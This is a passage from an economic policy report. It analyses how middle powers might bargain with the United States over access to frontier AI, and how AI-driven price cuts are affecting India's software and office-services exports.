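The group could strengthen suppliers in some ways. Joint investment in mines and refineries would reduce China's leverage over all the members, and regular meetings could help countries such as Japan and South Korea coordinate their demands. But the United States leads the group, and a promise to keep technology from China weakens the alternative that Davidson considers essential.

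In the simple bargaining model, that promise could reduce the supplier's share. Suppose the United States and a supplier can produce 100 together, and the United States would get 40 without a deal. If the supplier could earn 30 by selling to China instead, splitting the gains from the deal equally would give it 45. If it could earn only 10 without China, it would get 35. The supplier therefore loses 10 by making the promise unless the United States gives it something in return, such as guaranteed access to models.

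So far membership has not brought much protection. The June export controls applied to Japanese and British citizens as much as to anyone else, and in September the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. Since November, most buyers in Singapore and other listed countries have needed a licence for advanced American chips. Suppliers would be in a stronger position if they made their cooperation on China depend on written guarantees of access, but they have already signed the declaration.

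### Substitutes and divided suppliers

How much suppliers need each other depends on what they make. ASML's machines have no substitute, so the Netherlands could disrupt chip production alone. South Korea could cause a severe shortage of high-bandwidth memory but could not stop production completely, because the American company Micron also makes it. German and Japanese factories compete in many of the same markets, so if only one country withheld its goods, the other could profit by selling more.

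A supplier that can act alone may still hold back for fear of retaliation. Leicht warns that the United States could impose tariffs or withdraw intelligence or support for Ukraine. A group of countries would be harder to punish, but each member would be tempted to accept a private deal. Britain, Japan and South Korea still have fairly good relations with Washington, so they have the most to lose by joining a group that confronts it.

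The United States can also build substitutes, as it is doing with rare-earth magnets, and better AI should make this faster. A country could expand its factories at great expense, and ten years later American robots could be making the same goods more cheaply. Leicht replies that the United States cannot expand every industry at once while racing China. He accepts that no bottleneck lasts forever, and thinks middle powers should use the income from their current bottlenecks to prepare for whatever becomes scarce next.

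### When a lead becomes permanent

Leicht and Davidson both urge middle powers to bargain early, and research from RAND, an American policy institute, helps explain why. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies that compete to develop and use AGI. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead in technology, use of AI and investment reinforces itself, leaving the follower less and less able to compete.

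In a simplified version, a lead can become permanent or nearly disappear, depending on whether profits and experience from using AI increase it faster than imitation reduces it. Suppose the leader is 20 per cent ahead, and each year profits and experience increase its lead by 40 per cent while imitation reduces it by 25 per cent. The lead then grows by about 15 per cent a year and reaches 81 per cent after ten years. If profits and experience added only 10 per cent a year, the lead would instead shrink by 15 per cent a year, to about 4 per cent after ten years.

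The example also shows why investing early helps the follower more. Suppose the lead grows by 15 per cent a year and the follower can make one large investment that reduces it by 10 percentage points. If the follower invests at the start, the lead falls from 20 points to 10 and takes five years to return to 20. If it invests after ten years, the lead falls from 81 points to 71 and returns to 81 in one year.

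Neither investment stops the lead from growing. To stop it, the follower has to close at least as much of the gap each year as the leader adds, perhaps by gaining access to the leader's best models so that it can imitate faster. Access matters more for this reason than for the few months of extra productivity it brings.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found that some ended in convergence and others in extreme dominance. Either rapid AI self-improvement or ordinary reinvestment could produce a decisive advantage. A follower can often delay or avoid an advantage that builds up through investment, but it can do little about rapid self-improvement once that has begun.

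These results show what is possible rather than how likely it is. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and be used reliably. It treats hardware as a single constraint and includes only one kind of good, so it cannot represent a country whose small industry makes a part that everyone needs. Middle powers that control chokepoints could have more time than they do in the model.

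### The case for a joint allied model

Leicht thinks that if the frontier matters as much as he fears and Washington is unreliable, the only secure solution is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require around 3 million chips of the kind Nvidia sells for leading AI models. The ideal group would be the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Together they produce roughly $35 trillion a year, so the project would cost them less than 0.4 per cent of their income a year.

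Each government would pay its full share up front and could not get it back, which would make it harder for Washington to persuade members to leave. A private company organised like an American AI developer would do the work. To keep politicians from interfering in technical decisions, each country would appoint one person to deal with the company.

The project would need American help to escape American control. Nvidia would have to sell it the chips, and the project's engineers would want American coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. The US government could block both. The group could respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment and memory, but that would require the same unity that suppliers lack now. Leicht thinks the project's best chance may be that Americans would not take it seriously until it had the chips.

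A cheaper plan would be to build a model that stays a few months behind the best ones and let anyone use it. Leicht opposes this because it would give criminals dangerous abilities soon after those abilities appeared, and because it would not help if a lead of a few months were decisive. Such a model would still have some value in bargaining. For example, if access to the best American model is worth 100 to Europe and a slightly worse European model is worth 70, the United States could charge Europe at most 30 for access, instead of 100. Chinese models that anyone can download already provide some of this protection, but that depends on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

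Leicht thinks the joint project probably won't happen, because finance ministers would have to borrow enormous sums for something that might fail and has no clear customers. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Reed's summary of the interview. They recorded it on 19 June 2026, so by that estimate the project would already cost about $600 billion.

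He would start it only if the United States blocked the exchange of data centres for access and the political will suddenly appeared. But if the allies waited for a clear failure, the project would be more expensive and they would have less to bargain with. Sytsma's advice to prepare options in advance suggests a compromise. Governments could agree now on who would join, how much each would pay and what would trigger the project, without yet spending the money. A credible plan might also persuade the United States to offer better access, and the governments might then never need to carry it out.

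## India's software and office services exports

The Netherlands and South Korea can bargain over access to AI because they make machines and chips that AI developers need. India's largest services export is the work of software engineers and office staff who earn much less than their American and European counterparts. AI can already do part of that work, which could weaken India's position in a trade that pays for many of its imports.

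### How much India depends on these exports

India exported $221.4 billion of software services in the year to March 2026, 8.2 per cent more than the year before, according to the central bank's annual survey, reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The United States bought 54 per cent of them. More than two thirds were computer services, such as writing and maintaining clients' software, and most of the rest was office work such as bookkeeping.

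India's technology industry, including firms that serve Indian customers, employs 5.95 million people, according to The Core's *AI dampens tech hiring in India*. They make up about 1 per cent of Indian workers but earn a large part of the country's foreign currency.

India's goods imports exceeded its goods exports by $337.3 billion that year, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its services surplus covered 64 per cent of the gap, and money sent home by Indians abroad covered much of the rest. Software exports alone were worth more than the $174 billion India spent on imported oil. If they fell by a quarter and nothing else changed, India would lose about $55 billion a year, and its overall deficit with the rest of the world would roughly triple from $25 billion.

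### Growing exports and struggling firms

| Measure | Change in the year to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software exports, balance-of-payments figures | Up 12.8% |
| Software exports, survey figures | Up 8.2% |
| Exports of office services | Almost none |
| Revenue of the ten largest listed firms, in dollars | Up 3.6% |
| Technology jobs | Up 2.3% |

The two official measures of software exports differ, but both show healthy growth. However, the Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025) recorded that exports of office services stayed at about $56 billion after rising 11 per cent the year before.

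The revenue of the largest Indian firms has grown more slowly than the country's software exports. It was equal to 71.9 per cent of those exports in the year to March 2018 and 45.8 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). One likely reason is that foreign companies have opened their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, and hired engineers directly. In *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), the industry association Nasscom calls these centres a growth engine.

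The central bank's 2025 survey fits this explanation. Exports by private limited companies, the usual legal form for a foreign company's Indian subsidiary, grew by 11.6 per cent. Exports by public limited companies, which include the large Indian firms, grew by 1.3 per cent.

When a foreign client opens its own office in India instead of hiring an Indian firm, India keeps many of the jobs and export earnings but loses some bargaining power. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest Indian IT services firm, can refuse a contract if the price is too low, but an American bank's Indian subsidiary has to do what the bank decides. If AI improves, the bank can shrink that office without negotiating with a supplier.

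Hiring has recovered slightly at the Indian firms. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They added only 3,097 in the same months of 2025, mainly because TCS was laying off nearly 20,000 people. Infosys, the second largest, had only 551 more employees in September 2026 than a year earlier, EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) reports.

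More than 60 per cent of the new employees were recent graduates. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly staff with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. In the United States, AI seems to have done more harm to people starting their careers than to experienced workers. Indian graduates are cheap to hire, which may explain the difference.

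### What AI has done to contract prices

Before AI, clients usually got a discount of 15 to 25 per cent when they renewed a contract. AI now saves them 25 to 40 per cent, according to estimates by the investment bank Nomura in webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Nomura expects these price cuts to reduce Indian firms' revenue by 3 to 4 per cent in the year to March 2027. The loss is much smaller than the discounts partly because only some contracts come up for renewal each year. If a quarter of contracts came up for renewal, and AI added 14 percentage points to the usual discount, revenue would fall by 3.5 per cent.

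Suppliers are also taking more risk. HCLTech, another large Indian firm, agreed to go unpaid for the first year of a contract with the German energy company E.ON. Later payments depend partly on how much efficiency improves, according to people familiar with the deal cited in Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). Jimit Arora, head of the research firm Everest Group, said in the same article that "the odds are very much in favour of clients".

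Nomura thinks the pressure could ease within two or three quarters, because most of the business has already been through one round of price cuts. But clients could demand a second round if AI keeps improving.

### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

The ten largest firms' revenue grew by 14.7 per cent a year between 2006 and 2018. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight puts the industry's current growth at 2 to 4 per cent. Adding back Nomura's estimate of the price cuts would raise that to between 5 and 8 per cent, so the cuts explain roughly a third of the slowdown. This calculation does not account for work that clients now do themselves with AI, or for the tendency of firms to grow more slowly once they are large.

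Weak demand explains much of the rest. The ratings agency Crisil describes a four-year slowdown that AI, cautious clients and geopolitical uncertainty are now deepening (*India IT Sector Growth Muted Over AI Disruptions*, 2026). A weaker rupee has partly hidden the slowdown. The ten firms' revenue grew by about 8 per cent in rupees in the year to March 2026, more than twice as fast as in dollars.

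The distribution of losses across services and firms is better evidence of AI's effect than the total. Price cuts have been largest in software development, maintenance and infrastructure services, and AI is good at much of that work. Demand has also varied between firms. Between April and June 2026, revenue rose by 16 per cent at Persistent Systems and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, while four of the largest firms grew by 1 to 3 per cent. A large workforce used to help a firm win contracts, but it matters less when AI does more of the work.

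American visa policy has probably had a smaller effect. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which Indian firms use to send engineers to clients. Tougher visa rules have made firms hire more expensive subcontractors in the United States. But only about 8 per cent of India's software exports involve staff working at the client's site.

American tariffs apply to goods, so they can reduce software exports only indirectly, by making clients spend less. In the year to March 2026, India's software exports rose by 10.5 per cent to the United States and by 5.5 per cent to the rest of the world, which suggests that neither tariffs nor visas did much damage that year.

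### Delays that give Indian firms no leverage

Many things could slow AI's replacement of Indian staff, but a delay gives an Indian firm leverage only if the firm controls the cause. For example, a bank with an old computer system that AI can't handle still needs people to maintain it. If six firms can supply those people, the bank can make them compete, and none can charge much.

| What slows replacement | Who controls it | Leverage for the Indian firm |
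|---|---|---|
| Long contracts | Both sides, until the contract ends | Little, because clients can demand cuts before they renew |
| Clients' old systems | The client | None if other firms can maintain them |
| Liability for mistakes | Courts, regulators and the client | Some, if the firm accepts risks that others refuse |
| Rules on moving data | Governments, mostly abroad | None, and strict rules can keep work out of India |
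| Knowledge of the client's business | Partly the Indian firm | The most, until someone writes the knowledge down |
| Checking AI's work | Anyone with experienced staff | Some, but clients can hire their own checkers |

*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients have begun to renegotiate contracts before they expire. If three engineers with AI can do work that used to take five, a client still paying for five has reason to seek new terms. The research firm Gartner says that such renegotiations are not yet widespread. A services firm that holds a client to the existing terms may lose that client when the contract expires, so the contract protects the firm's income more than its bargaining position.

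Knowledge of the client's business is more valuable. Suppose any competent firm could maintain a bank's software for 70 a year, but a new supplier would first have to spend 60 learning how it works. Spread over a three-year contract, that adds 20 a year, so the existing supplier can charge up to 90. If AI can read the old code and explain it, a new supplier might learn the system for 15, and the existing supplier could then charge at most 75. Instead of finding a new supplier, the bank could also hire some of the old one's engineers for its own office in India.

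Liability could help large Indian firms for longer. A bank remains responsible to its regulator when software fails, so it may pay extra for a supplier that will check AI's work and cover any losses. Small competitors may be unable to afford to offer that guarantee, but large American consulting firms can, and AI companies could too as their systems become more reliable.

Nomura thinks the claim that AI will make Indian firms obsolete is exaggerated, because clients will still need help fitting AI into their operations. That is a good reason to expect the firms to survive, but competition for the work could keep their prices low.

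No single Indian firm controls a bottleneck, but the government could in theory create one by ordering every firm to stop serving foreign clients. Many banks and retailers could not replace so many workers quickly. But India would immediately lose the money it uses to buy oil, and clients would have a strong reason to automate the work or move it elsewhere. The threat would therefore be much less credible than China's threat to withhold magnets.

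### What else India could offer or withhold

India's 1.4 billion people are a more promising source of leverage, because AI companies want them as customers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of a paid version of ChatGPT. India could ban a popular foreign AI service, as it banned the video app TikTok in 2020. But Indian software firms need the best AI models to compete, so banning those models would hurt India too.

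AI companies can collect data directly from users, so the Indian government gains leverage over data only if it passes laws to control it. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI developers pay royalties for training on copyrighted work. This would bring some money to authors and publishers but do little for software engineers.

Engineers are also scarce in some fields. According to Sharma, jobs in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering are growing by about 16 per cent a year, even though technology hiring overall has fallen by 3 per cent. These engineers can ask for higher pay, but the government cannot easily withhold their work in negotiations, especially when they already work for foreign companies.

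Data-centre sites are easier for a government to control. Google's planned $15 billion data-centre project in India has raised concerns about water and wildlife. So far, however, India has offered concessions to attract such projects rather than demanding concessions from the companies. Its 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres.

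India has had more success with an older request, to make it cheaper to send staff abroad. Alongside a trade agreement signed in July 2025, Britain agreed to exempt Indian employees on temporary postings from its social security contributions for up to three years. The exemption saves money for Indian firms and their staff, but British clients can still use AI instead of Indian staff.

### Can trade grow while India loses?

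*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from trade. These countries mostly sell things made with cheap labour or natural resources, and AI could reduce the need for both. Their exports would then fall in price relative to their imports, and whole countries could become poorer even as world output grew.

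A government can tax people who gain from new technology and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. They recommend international rules on taxing digital business, a global minimum tax on capital, and stronger action against monopolies. They also suggest that developing countries look for new opportunities in agriculture and services as manufacturing becomes a less reliable route to growth. They wrote this in 2021, before AI could do much programming, when software services looked safer than they do now.

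The World Trade Organization is more optimistic. Its *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) estimates that by 2040 AI could make world trade 34 to 37 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, and world output 12 to 13 per cent larger. The report gives three reasons for the growth in trade: AI lowers the cost of trading, companies sell more AI services across borders, and productivity rises fastest in industries that already trade a lot.

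The scenarios differ in how far governments improve their policies and how far poorer countries catch up in technology. World trade grows by a similar amount in all of them, so a large increase would not show that poorer countries had caught up. The technology in these estimates is also much less powerful than the AGI in Restrepo's model, since it adds only 12 to 13 per cent to output by 2040, or less than 1 percentage point of growth a year.

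Trade could grow as the WTO expects while India loses in the way Korinek and Stiglitz fear. Suppose an American company pays an Indian firm $100 for a piece of work. AI lowers the price to $60, and the Indian firm pays $20 of that to an American AI company. If the lower price leads clients to buy twice as much work, India exports $120 of services and imports $40 of AI. Total trade rises from $100 to $160, but India keeps only $80. It would need to sell two and a half times as much work as before to keep $100.

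Extra demand has so far been large enough to offset lower prices. Software exports grew by 8 to 13 per cent in the year to March 2026 even as clients pushed prices down, so foreign companies were probably buying considerably more Indian work. Exports of office services have stopped growing, and this may be the first part of the trade where lower prices no longer bring in enough new business.
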